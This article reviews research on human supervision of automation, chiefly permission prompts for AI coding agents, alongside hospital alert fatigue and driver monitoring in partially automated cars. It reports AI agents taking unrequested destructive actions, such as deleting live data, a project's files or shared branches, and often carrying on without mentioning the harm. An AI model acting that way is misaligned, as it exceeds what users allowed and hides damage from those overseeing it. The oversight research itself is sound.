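Records of real work offer some support for the experiment. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The agent took a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting data from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Unlike the testers, these users had their own work at stake. But they had chosen which mode to use, and an AI model graded the harm, so the difference is a poor measure of the check's effect.

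### Requests that people can understand

People do much better when requests are few and easy to understand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people who do not work in software to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. One group of 34 had to approve or refuse each of 18 actions, described in everyday language. Eleven were necessary for the assistant's tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

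These participants refused 59.6% of the unnecessary actions and approved 94.1% of the necessary ones, spending about eight seconds on each request. Most approved an unrequested phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would presumably welcome, but they refused 68% of the other six unnecessary actions.

That is several times the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command, but the experiments differ in almost every respect. Yan's participants had no other work to do, and nearly 40% of the requests they saw were for something unnecessary. A programmer would have little use for an agent that overstepped so often. Unnecessary actions are also not always dangerous, so some approvals were a matter of personal preference. Still, the result shows that people do not approve every request automatically.

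Approval prompts from coding agents are often much harder to understand. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents mishandling files. The reports described confirmed harm in 158 cases and security weaknesses in the rest. They found that problems with human review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide well. A few involved both problems.

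An approval request can be short and still leave out what a programmer needs to judge it. For instance, a request to run a setup script may show the script's name but none of its code, so a programmer who reads every word can still approve a script that does serious damage.

In these reports, people had switched off the prompts more than twice as often as they had received a bad one. Many did so to avoid hundreds of requests. One Cursor user turned off a protection against deletions so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. At least some of the loss was permanent in 40% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether users had recovered.

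These reports are better evidence of how approval fails than of how often it fails. People chose to publish them, so the collection probably contains too many spectacular losses, and it cannot show how often agents cause harm. It also leaves out cases where someone read a prompt, saw the danger and refused.

### Commands and plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. But they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work.

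The 97% approval rate is weaker evidence of inattention than it seems. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and the rest are fine. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all commands, and someone who never read them would approve 100%. When nearly all requests are safe, an approval rate can't show whether a reviewer is careful. If dangerous commands are this rare, most of the 3% that users refuse must be harmless commands that they consider unnecessary or misguided.

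Anthropic's earlier article gave an approval rate of 93%, so the share of refusals has more than halved since then. Perhaps users now read requests less carefully, but the agent may also be proposing better commands.

As of June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Anthropic found that 5% of these rules allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

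Plans are probably easier to judge than commands because they concern decisions that people already make themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, estimates that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each user message set off about ten actions on average, so a person who approves one plan may be spared many smaller decisions, or may still face a prompt for each command. If four plans in ten need changing, a reviewer has good reason to expect a problem, which should make them more willing to reject a plan.

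But people can reject a plan simply to ask for changes, and they lose little by doing so because the agent has not started work. The 39% figure therefore does not show that people would notice a dangerous step in a plan. To find out, researchers would have to plant one, as Anthropic did with commands.

A sensible plan can also lead to a harmful command. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent found branches on the shared server and tried to delete them, although the user might have meant only the copies on their own computer. If the agent had first presented a plan to clean up old branches, the user might well have approved it.

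### What developers say they do

Many developers admit that they approve requests without looking closely. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission prompts. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

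Respondents also said they concentrated on the most important requests. About 77% said they checked more carefully when an agent wanted to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. If these answers are accurate, it is surprising that Anthropic's testers missed so many clearly dangerous commands. The difference between the samples may be part of the reason, but people may also overestimate how careful they are. In the same survey, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read requests carefully.

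Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a settled preference. One interviewee said that with three hours to deliver a piece of work, they would read nothing and only test the result. A tool that learned from such approvals could wrongly register a developer's haste as trust.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of action, including running destructive commands and reading files that contain secrets. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. The share was similar among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote (61%) and among the others (67%).

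One reason may be that programmers can inspect code after it is written, but they have to predict what a command will do before it runs. The command's effects may never appear in the finished code. Developers who inspected the exact changes an agent made to their code were less likely to approve several of the riskier kinds of action without scrutiny, perhaps because they were used to checking something concrete.

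Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on systems whose failure could injure people also reported approving six of the seven kinds of action less carefully than other developers did.

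Learning about incidents probably doesn't make people careless. Those who know more about the risks may also be more willing to admit to checking carelessly. Either way, the finding gives little support to the idea that developers would check more carefully if they knew what could go wrong. It fits the earlier experiments in which general warnings did little to help people find rare targets.

Although 83% of the developers said that agents reduced their workload, 63% rated at least half of the supervisory activities in the survey as very or extremely demanding. Half of the developers said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who found it harder to monitor agents while doing other work were somewhat more likely to say this.

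Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own habits, so their percentages may not hold for developers in general. Wu and colleagues point out that approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable.

### Inattention or better-placed attention

Experienced users seem to supervise agents differently from beginners. Anthropic's measurements of Claude Code, reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, show that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. After about 750 sessions, that rises to more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to the Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's own account. A turn is everything the agent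 does in response to one message.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action in advance, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. On this view, experienced users have shifted their attention from individual requests, nearly all of which are harmless, to the direction of the work. That would make them more like Moray's well-calibrated supervisor than a complacent one.

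Approving requests without reading them could be sensible for the same reason that the programmer in the earlier example stopped checking a very reliable agent. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and reading each one takes eight seconds, as it did in Yan's experiment, a developer would spend about 22 hours reading for every dangerous request. A developer with good backups might reasonably skip the reading, but a developer whose agent can reach a company's live database should read the requests.

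However, the rise in interruptions may be less impressive than it looks. People who have switched off the approval prompts have to interrupt the agent to stop it, whereas those who approve each action can refuse one. Experienced users may also set longer tasks, which give them more chances to interrupt in each turn. In Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions, a message from a novice at the task led to about five actions, and a message from an expert led to about 12. If turns lengthened this much as people got used to Claude Code, interruptions would have risen from 5% to 9% of turns but fallen from 1% to 0.75% of actions.

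People also interrupt agents mainly to correct their work, rather than to prevent damage. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% because it had changed more than they wanted. Only 34% did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Developers who gave agents more freedom tended to review the remaining approval requests less closely and were no more likely to use other safeguards.

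Anthropic counted approvals and interruptions, not harm, so its figures do not show whether experienced users let more damage through. When these users switch off the prompts and watch the agent instead, they take on much the same job as the driver of a level 2 car. They may be well placed to catch a poor approach but not a dangerous command, because a programmer may have several minutes to stop an agent that has misunderstood its task, while a command that deletes a folder can finish before anyone has read it. The agent may not alert them to a problem either. In 68% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues knew how an agent had reacted to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had happened.

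## Limiting how often a tool interrupts

A tool can interrupt its supervisors so rarely that their attention lapses, or so often that they approve out of habit. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, the behavioural scientist Michael Hallsworth calls these problems "vigilance atrophy" and "verification burden". He points out that both can affect the same person on the same day, and that they need almost opposite remedies.

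An interruption budget limits how many times a tool may ask for a person's attention in a given period, in the hope that people will think harder about each request if they get fewer. The tool then has to handle everything else on its own, including any dangers it fails to detect.

### Alerts that clinicians override

Much of the evidence on excessive requests comes from medicine. When a doctor prescribes a drug, hospital software checks it against the patient's record and shows an alert if, for example, the patient is allergic to it or already takes something that interacts with it. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert.

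Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Depending on the study, experts who checked the records judged between 29% and 100% of these overrides appropriate, often because the patient had taken the drug before without trouble. But in one study, patients had 16.5 adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones.

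Prescribers often override alerts even when the software labels them severe. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts that the software at a large teaching hospital classed as "very severe". Prescribers overrode 88% of them. One combination of two types of blood thinner caused about half of all the alerts. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. A high override rate, like a high approval rate for an agent's commands, therefore does not show that people are careless.

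Hospital staff also switch off alarms, much as programmers switch off permission prompts. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews research on devices that track patients' vital signs. Of 48 studies that examined alerts, 30 found that their effects were mainly negative. Nurses ignored some alarms, including ones that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and sometimes disabled them.

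There are at least two explanations for alert fatigue. People may get too many alerts to sort the useful from the useless, or they may get used to an alert and stop noticing it. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) compares these explanations using three and a half years of records from 112 clinicians at family practices in and around New York. Each clinician typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and about 1,000 drug alerts. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

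Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept a reminder for every five-percentage-point rise in the share that repeated an earlier reminder about the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no clear difference. Ancker and colleagues also found little sign that clinicians became less responsive to new reminders over time. Of the six reminders they could track, only one, for flu vaccination, had an acceptance rate that peaked early and then declined, probably because patients who came in later had already had the vaccine elsewhere.

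These figures suggest that adding reminders can reduce the total number that clinicians accept. Suppose they accept 40% of reminders when they get one per visit, and each additional reminder actually causes a 30% drop in that rate. Over 100 visits, they would accept 40 reminders at one per visit, 56 at two, 59 at three, but only 55 at four. The median in the study was 3.2 reminders per visit.

The reminders may not have caused the drop, though. Clinicians who get more reminders probably have sicker patients, who leave less time for routine advice, and Ancker and colleagues could only roughly adjust for this. The earlier research they cite is also mixed. An influential review found no link between the number of alerts and the share that doctors overrode, but in another study the response rate to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, as one would expect if people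 get used to them.

The evidence on repeated alerts is clearer. Once clinicians had overridden a reminder, they overrode 88% of its repeats for the same patient. For drug alerts, they overrode 99.9% of repeats. Software could stop showing most of these repeats with very little loss.

### What happened when hospitals cut alerts

Removing alerts can raise the acceptance rate without making anyone more attentive. Ancker and colleagues mention pharmacists who overrode 93% of alerts before their hospital removed irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards, so the share they accepted doubled from 7% to 14%. Removing half of all alerts would have doubled that share if the pharmacists had always overridden the removed alerts and treated the rest as before. A trial has to measure patient outcomes to show a real benefit.

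A trial in nine Dutch intensive care units came closer to this. Researchers switched the units, in random order, to software that warned doctors only about drug combinations considered high-risk in intensive care. After statistical adjustment, patients received 12% fewer of these combinations. According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (2024), staff also monitored patients better when such a combination was unavoidable, and patients spent less time in intensive care.

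However, four of the nine units had not used interaction alerts before the trial, so the 12% combines the effect of removing unhelpful alerts with the effect of introducing useful ones. It also leaves out the lower-risk combinations that the software did not flag, some of which may have harmed patients.

In *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) tested reducing the use of alarms that alert nurses when a patient at risk of falling gets up. Earlier research had found that about half of these alarms were false, and that nurses who were not already in the room took an average of 65 seconds to respond. Eighteen Melbourne hospital wards began with their usual alarms and switched, in random order, to few alarms or none. Hospital representatives had agreed beforehand that the alarms were worth their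 cost only if they prevented at least 2 falls per 1,000 patient-days.

Wards had an estimated 0.22 more falls per 1,000 patient-days with few alarms and 0.90 more with none. Allowing for chance, the increase could have been as large as 2.00 with few alarms, just inside the limit, and 3.68 with none, which is above it. Hospitals can probably use fewer of these alarms without exceeding the limit, but the trial did not establish whether they can use none. Wards that were supposed to use no alarms did so in only 29 of 45 monthly observations.

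Some interruptions are worth making. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* compares two periods of treatment for bacterial sinusitis. In the first period, the software logged an alert without interrupting the prescriber, and 7% of patients got the best antibiotic treatment. In the second, the alert interrupted the prescriber, and 30% did. Prescribers typically took seven seconds to acknowledge it. Something else might have changed between the two periods, but other care for sinusitis, used as a comparison, hardly did. A limit on interruptions that suppressed this alert would save prescribers seven seconds but make their prescribing much worse.

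### When an interruption is worth its cost

Eric Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), gave a general rule for when software should interrupt. His example was LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

Under the rule, the program picks the option with the highest expected value, meaning the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 points. Opening the calendar is worth 4 points if the user wants it and −4 if not. Asking is worth 3 points if the user wants the calendar, because answering takes a moment, and −1 if not. If *p* is the probability that the user wants it, the expected values are

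asking: 3*p* − (1 − *p*)

acting: 4*p* − 4(1 − *p*).

The program should do nothing when *p* is below 25%, ask when *p* is between 25% and 75%, and act when *p* is above 75%.

The thresholds depend on the user's situation. If the user is concentrating on something else and the penalty for a needless question rises from 1 point to 2, the program should ask only when *p* is between 40% and about 67%. Software usually has to guess how busy someone is, so *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, a conference paper from the same year, averages the penalty over the possibilities. If there is a 70% chance that the user is concentrating, when an alert carries a penalty of 5 points, and a 30% chance that the user is idle, when the penalty is 1, the expected penalty is 3.8 points. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017) describes a survey of phone users by Rosenthal and colleagues, who found that the burden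 of an interruption also varied from person to person and recommended personalised models.

The same reasoning applies to an agent's permission prompts. Suppose a command is dangerous with probability *p*, the damage would cost *L*, and the person would stop a dangerous command with probability *d*. If a prompt costs *c* in lost time, the agent should ask when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

If a prompt costs 50 cents, a dangerous command would do $500 of damage, and the person catches half of all dangerous commands, the agent should ask about any command with more than a 0.2% chance of being dangerous.

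This calculation assumes that answering one prompt doesn't affect how the person handles the next. If each prompt makes people slightly less careful, its cost also includes the harm from dangerous commands they miss later. Suppose each prompt lowers the chance of catching a later dangerous command by two percentage points, and the agent will ask about one more dangerous command that day. The prompt then costs another $10 (2% of $500), which raises the threshold from 0.2% to 4.2%. If people really become less careful this quickly, a tool whose threshold is based only on the time a prompt takes will ask far too often.

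### Simulated supervisors

Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, modelled how unnecessary advice reduces people's engagement with an AI. In their simulation, a person makes a series of decisions. Without help, they are always right about familiar ones but only 30% of the time about unfamiliar ones. The AI can offer advice, which is always correct, and the person's probability of following it depends on their engagement with the AI.

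Each piece of advice lowers engagement by 30% if the person would have been right without it. If the advice prevents a mistake, or the person ignores it and decides wrongly, engagement moves 30% of the way back towards its maximum. After five unnecessary pieces of advice in a row, someone who started fully engaged will follow the next one only about 17% of the time.

The AI cannot observe engagement, so it estimates engagement from the person's decisions and plans ahead. In a run of 100 decisions that alternated between 20 familiar and 20 unfamiliar ones, the simulated person was right 91% of the time when the AI chose when to advise, 85% when it always advised and 77% when it never did. The AI did best by staying silent on familiar decisions. When familiarity changed at random, the advantage over constant advice shrank to three percentage points (86.6% compared with 83.6%). There was no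 advantage when the person was right about only 80% of familiar decisions, because the best strategy was then to always advise.

Steyvers and Mayer did not test the model on people, and two of its assumptions favour silence. In the model, the AI always identifies familiar decisions correctly, and the person's engagement never falls while the AI is quiet. The model therefore cannot show whether a long silence would make people stop paying attention.

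Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applied a similar idea to AI agents. It builds on research such as *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), which lets an expert's accuracy change with workload instead of treating it as fixed. In Turan's simulation, an automated guard scores the risk of each action and asks a reviewer about those above a threshold. The reviewer has a capacity, *C*, and starts to miss things after that many requests. At the *n*th request, the probability of catching a dangerous action is

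*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, half at the 50th, and one in five from the 65th on.

Turan ran the simulation on 125 coding-agent actions with three different capacities:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when asking about all |
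|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, asking about every action was worse than asking about roughly two-thirds of them. But this result follows from a fatigue curve that Turan assumed and did not measure in people. The shares of actions that worked best are also not a guide for real agents, because Turan deliberately chose hard cases and counted 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous, whereas nearly all requests in ordinary coding work are harmless.

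In a smaller example, closer to ordinary work, an agent takes 100 actions, five of which are dangerous and evenly spread, and its reviewer has a capacity of 25. If the agent asks about all 100, the reviewer's average reliability is 0.556, so about 2.2 dangerous actions get through. If it asks only about the 25 that look riskiest, and these include four of the dangerous ones, the reviewer catches all four and one gets through.

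The limit helps only if the guard's requests include a larger share of the dangerous actions than the tired reviewer would have caught when asked about everything, which is 56% here. If the 25 requests include three of the five dangerous actions, two get through, which is slightly better than asking about everything. Including only two would let three through, which is worse. Choosing requests at random would include 25% of the dangerous actions on average.

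Limiting interruptions helps less when people tire less, so the guard has to be better to make the limit worthwhile. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 13.6% overall. On those figures, a limit that kept people as fresh as they were at the start would still make them catch fewer dangerous commands if it hid more than a fifth of them. At best, it would raise detection to 17%, whereas the simulation assumes that a fresh reviewer catches everything, which Turan acknowledges is optimistic. A limit might achieve more over several months if it kept people from getting into the habit of approving everything, but one session is too short to test that.

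### Quotas, thresholds, batches and pauses

The simplest interruption budget is a fixed quota, such as five questions a day. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, a study of reminders to help patients stop smoking, suggests showing a reminder at most two or three times per visit. Clinicians who postponed the reminder saved no time, partly because the reminder kept reappearing. A quota is easy to understand and firmly limits the burden, but dangers do not occur at a steady rate. An agent that uses up its five questions by noon must either stop work or go ahead without asking. If it saves questions for later, it may make a mistake that one of the unused questions could have prevented.

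A quota also counts every question equally, however much effort it takes to answer. Confirming a file name takes a second, while reviewing a change to a database may take ten minutes. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), which evaluates how AI agents use a limited allowance of interruptions during a task, therefore compares agents both when they ask the same number of questions and when they place the same burden on the user.

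A risk threshold, as in Horvitz's rule and Turan's simulation, lets a tool ask more questions when there is more danger. But it depends on accurate risk estimates. To catch every dangerous action, Turan's guard had to ask about nearly all the safe ones too. People may also disagree about what is risky. When Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions in the roles of three different reviewers, the cautious reviewer considered 45 safe and the pragmatic one 87. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones.

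A threshold can also be too low if the people who set it do not have to answer the alerts. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* found that hospital administrators considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations or respond to safety events. Clinicians who received the alerts cared whether the alerts changed treatment and helped patients. By the administrators' standard, an alert can succeed even if everyone overrides it. The study proposes judging alerts partly by whether they interrupt in proportion to how critical the problem is.

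A tool can also hold its questions back and present them in a batch. This saves the time people lose switching between tasks, but they still make just as many decisions. If fatigue depends on the number of requests, as Turan assumes, batching does not reduce it. A list of 20 commands with a single approval button may even make careless approval easier. Batching also works only when the actions can wait, because an agent that needs an answer before its next step has to stop or guess.

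A tool can also wait for a natural pause in the person's work. Horvitz recorded how long people spent on an email before turning to their calendar. They took longer over longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut adjusted how long it waited before offering help. Participants in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart. One said they opened it "with a very specific goal" and that the alert was not a priority right then. Microsoft advises timing interruptions to suit the user's current task and environment.

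This evidence shows what people prefer and dismiss, not how many dangers they catch. Still, when a question can wait, holding it until a pause is less risky than using a quota or a threshold, because the person still sees every question. Waiting doesn't work for urgent warnings, such as when a driver is heading for a barrier.

### What people learn from silence

The main objection to limiting interruptions is that people may start to assume everything is fine whenever the tool is quiet. The researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished between compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance, which is taking no precautions when it is silent. A nurse who hurries to a patient's bed when the alarm sounds is complying with it, and one who skips a check because it hasn't sounded is relying on it.

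Experiments suggest that people do not keep compliance and reliance separate, though logically compliance should depend on how often the alarm is right when it sounds, and reliance on how often nothing is wrong when it is silent. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students do a joystick tracking task while watching a hard-to-read gauge, which went out of its safe range in half of the 80 trials. Some students had no alarm, and some had a perfect one. A third group had an alarm that caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 safe trials. The rest had one that never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

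Students whose alarm missed failures stopped relying on its silence. They watched the gauge themselves and caught 95% of the failures it missed, but they still responded quickly when it sounded. False alarms had a broader effect. Students who got them took 1.7 seconds to respond to a real alarm, compared with 0.4 seconds for those with a perfect alarm. They also did worse on the tracking task while the alarm was silent, presumably because they were still checking the gauge even though their alarm never missed a failure.

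These students knew in advance what kind of mistake to expect, and people soon learn to keep watching when an alarm misses four failures in five. A good tool misses far fewer, so its users get fewer reminders to watch. If false alarms make people distrust a tool's silence, removing them could make people trust that silence more, whether or not it has become a more reliable sign that nothing is wrong.

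Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler reported this pattern in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012). Students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, a task meant to resemble baggage screening. Before each image, they saw either a red cue, indicating that it contained a 3, or a green cue, indicating that it did not. In two groups of about 15 students, the green cue was right 90% of the time. The red cue was right 75% of the time for one group and 95% for the other. Only the students whose red cue was right 95% of the time relied on the green cue, although it was equally trustworthy in both groups.

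More reliance did no harm in this experiment, because students would have scored better by always following the cues. But unlike in most supervision, half of the images contained the target, and students learned after each one whether they had been right. By contrast, a programmer whose agent runs a command without asking may never find out that it should have asked.

An interruption budget makes requests more accurate in much the same way. In the example with 100 actions, one request in 20 concerns a dangerous action when the agent asks about everything, compared with about one in six when it asks only about the 25 riskiest. The requests are more worth reading, but the agent takes the other 75 actions without asking, and one of those is dangerous. If the better requests lead people to trust the agent to ask when it should, they will be less likely to look for the remaining dangerous action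 themselves.

How much this matters depends on whether people would have noticed the problem without an alert. In the example, that action already counts as missed, so trusting the agent's silence cannot make the result worse. Such trust could make it worse for a driver, who can see the road, or for a programmer who follows the agent's work and interrupts when something looks wrong. Limiting requests is therefore safest when people are unlikely to notice a problem without an alert, and most dangerous when they have been catching problems that the tool misses.

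People may adjust if they know that a tool now interrupts less often. In the fall-alarm trial, nurses on wards with fewer alarms more often placed patients where they were visible from outside the room. But on wards that were meant to have no alarms, patients were less likely to have a call bell within reach, so the adjustment was not always for the better. The nurses knew about the change because researchers had told them. A programmer who answers 25 requests learns nothing from them about the other 75 actions. To find out whether it is safe for the agent not to ask about those actions, someone has to check a sample of them, or plant errors among them and see whether anyone notices.

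## Keeping the supervisor active

Even when a tool interrupts less often, its supervisor still has to be paying attention when it does. Designers have tried to keep supervisors engaged by monitoring them, handing back some of the work, planting errors for them to find, and making them reach their own judgement before they see the tool's output.

### Monitoring the driver

A car infers attention from signs that usually accompany it, because it cannot measure attention directly. A torque sensor detects whether the driver is turning the steering wheel slightly, a capacitive sensor detects touch, and a camera follows the driver's eyes or head. If the car finds no sign of attention, it issues escalating reminders, and some cars eventually lock the driver out of the automation.

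In the month-long Tesla study described earlier, drivers received more first reminders over time but let fewer of them escalate. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) reports the full results and shows how drivers did this. The first reminder was silent, appeared only on the central screen and could last about 15 seconds before a tone sounded. Drivers ended 66% of the alerts by nudging the wheel, sometimes with a knee, and another 14% by turning a scroll wheel on it, neither of which required looking at the road.

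In the first week, drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of alerts, so most alerts went to people who were holding the wheel too still. By the fourth week, that share fell to 43%. Over the month, the share of time drivers spent with both hands off the wheel around a first reminder rose by 33 percentage points. Several short distractions may be safer than one long one, but IIHS points out that if lapses become frequent enough, the supposed attention between them has little value.

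Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the last. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on within about five minutes, two of them after only two seconds. The lockout therefore forced these drivers to drive, which reminders could not do. But lockouts were poorly targeted, since in eight of the nine with usable video, the driver's hands were on the wheel when the first alert began.

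Every driver in the study received reminders, so the study cannot show how drivers would have behaved without them. For about a third of the alerts that never escalated, the video was also too poor to establish where the driver was looking around the time of the alert.

False alarms are one drawback of monitoring drivers. For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla users, some of whom said that Autopilot had switched itself off while they were supervising it. The interviewees came from online forums, so their accounts cannot establish how often this happens. Still, a driver who gets alerts while watching the road has reason to see them as a nuisance and silence them. But drivers may object to monitoring less than carmakers fear. In a survey described in IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation*, drivers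 appeared to prefer systems that required them to stay engaged.

#### Looking without reacting

A camera makes it harder for drivers to pass the attention check by resting a knee on the steering wheel, but a poor rule for interpreting the camera's data can let them pass while barely watching the road. In the San Antonio crash, a glance at the road lasting a fifth of a second was enough to reset BlueCruise's timer.

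Even a driver who is watching the road may not step in. In 2018 Trent Victor and colleagues published test-track experiments in which people supervised a highly reliable car for about half an hour before it failed to avoid a stationary car or a large bag in its path. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 drivers still crashed while looking at the object, although the researchers had explained the system's limits to some of them. These drivers apparently expected the car to deal with it. Sensors that track hands and eyes could not have identified the problem in advance, because the drivers had wrongly predicted what the car would do.

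Designers can also give drivers something to think about before they become inattentive. *How simple prompts can make partially automated cars safer* (Shipman, 2025) describes experiments in which prompts during automated driving made people better at taking the wheel. In the first experiment, even prompts unrelated to driving helped, which the researchers attribute to the prompts keeping the driver's mental workload at a suitable level. But the prompts were not enough when drivers were absorbed in a demanding task of their own. Prompts may therefore help a bored driver more than one who is reading messages.

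#### Rules and ratings

Regulators increasingly expect cars to track drivers' eyes. UN Regulation 171, which took effect in September 2024, requires level 2 systems in countries that apply it to monitor the driver's engagement, escalate warnings if the driver does not respond, and eventually stop the car. A separate EU rule has applied to all new cars, with or without partial automation, since July 2026. It requires a warning when the driver looks down and away from the road for too long, which above 50 km/h means more than 3.5 seconds.

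Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, also tests whether cars detect repeated short glances. Its protocol counts a driver as distracted if glances away from the road add up to ten seconds within a 30-second period. The driver in San Antonio looked away for an estimated 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds, so he would have counted as distracted, even though BlueCruise classified him as attentive. Since January 2026, Euro NCAP's ratings have given driver monitoring more weight. Cars also score better if they warn or brake earlier when the driver is distracted.

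In the US, the pressure on carmakers has come largely from recalls and from IIHS. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* rated the safeguards of 11 of the first 14 systems "poor". Many systems did not adequately check whether the driver was looking at the road or ready to take over, and many issued reminders too late or too gently. A good rating shows that a car has the recommended safeguards but doesn't show that its drivers crash less often.

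### Giving some of the work back

If people stop watching because the machine leaves them nothing to do, designers could have it return some of the work. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*. They ran three 30-minute sessions on the same kind of flight simulation as the 1993 experiment, again with an automatic routine monitoring the engine gauges.

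In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group had to watch the gauges without the routine for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly had to do this. A control group kept the routine throughout. All the groups detected few of the routine's failures during the first 40 minutes. When the routine resumed after the ten minutes, both groups that had worked without it detected significantly more of its failures than before.

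A period of manual work may break the habit of ignoring the gauges, and it gives people recent practice at recognising a fault. Returning the task only to people who need it achieves this with less disruption, but the machine must then measure how well each person is monitoring, which is easy in an experiment with planned failures but hard in a real cockpit.

The benefit may also depend on how long the manual period lasts. Jones (2007), in *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, had 54 students complete four 25-minute sessions. Half took over the automated task for five minutes after about every 20 minutes of automation. They detected more malfunctions and responded faster while they had manual control, but the improvement did not last once the automation resumed. Five minutes may be too short to change a habit. Each combination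 of group and reliability level had only nine people, so the experiment could also have missed a modest lasting effect.

This remedy becomes harder to justify as the machine improves. In an invented example, people make mistakes in 2% of cases when they do the work themselves, and doing a ninth of it by hand doubles the share of the machine's failures they catch, from 30% to 60%. If the machine fails 1% of the time, the rate of uncorrected failures falls from 0.7% to about 0.58%. If the machine fails only 0.1% of the time, the rate rises from 0.07% to about 0.26%, because the person's own mistakes outweigh the extra failures caught. The example suggests that returning work to people during normal operation makes least sense with the very reliable machines that people are most likely to ignore. Practice in a simulator avoids this problem because mistakes there do no harm.

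#### Sharing the steering

A carmaker can also leave part of the task with the driver all the time. With cooperative steering, the lane-centring system stays on while the driver steers within the lane, for example to give a lorry more room. A driver with a hand on the wheel can feel corrections that are too small to see and usually reacts faster when something goes wrong.

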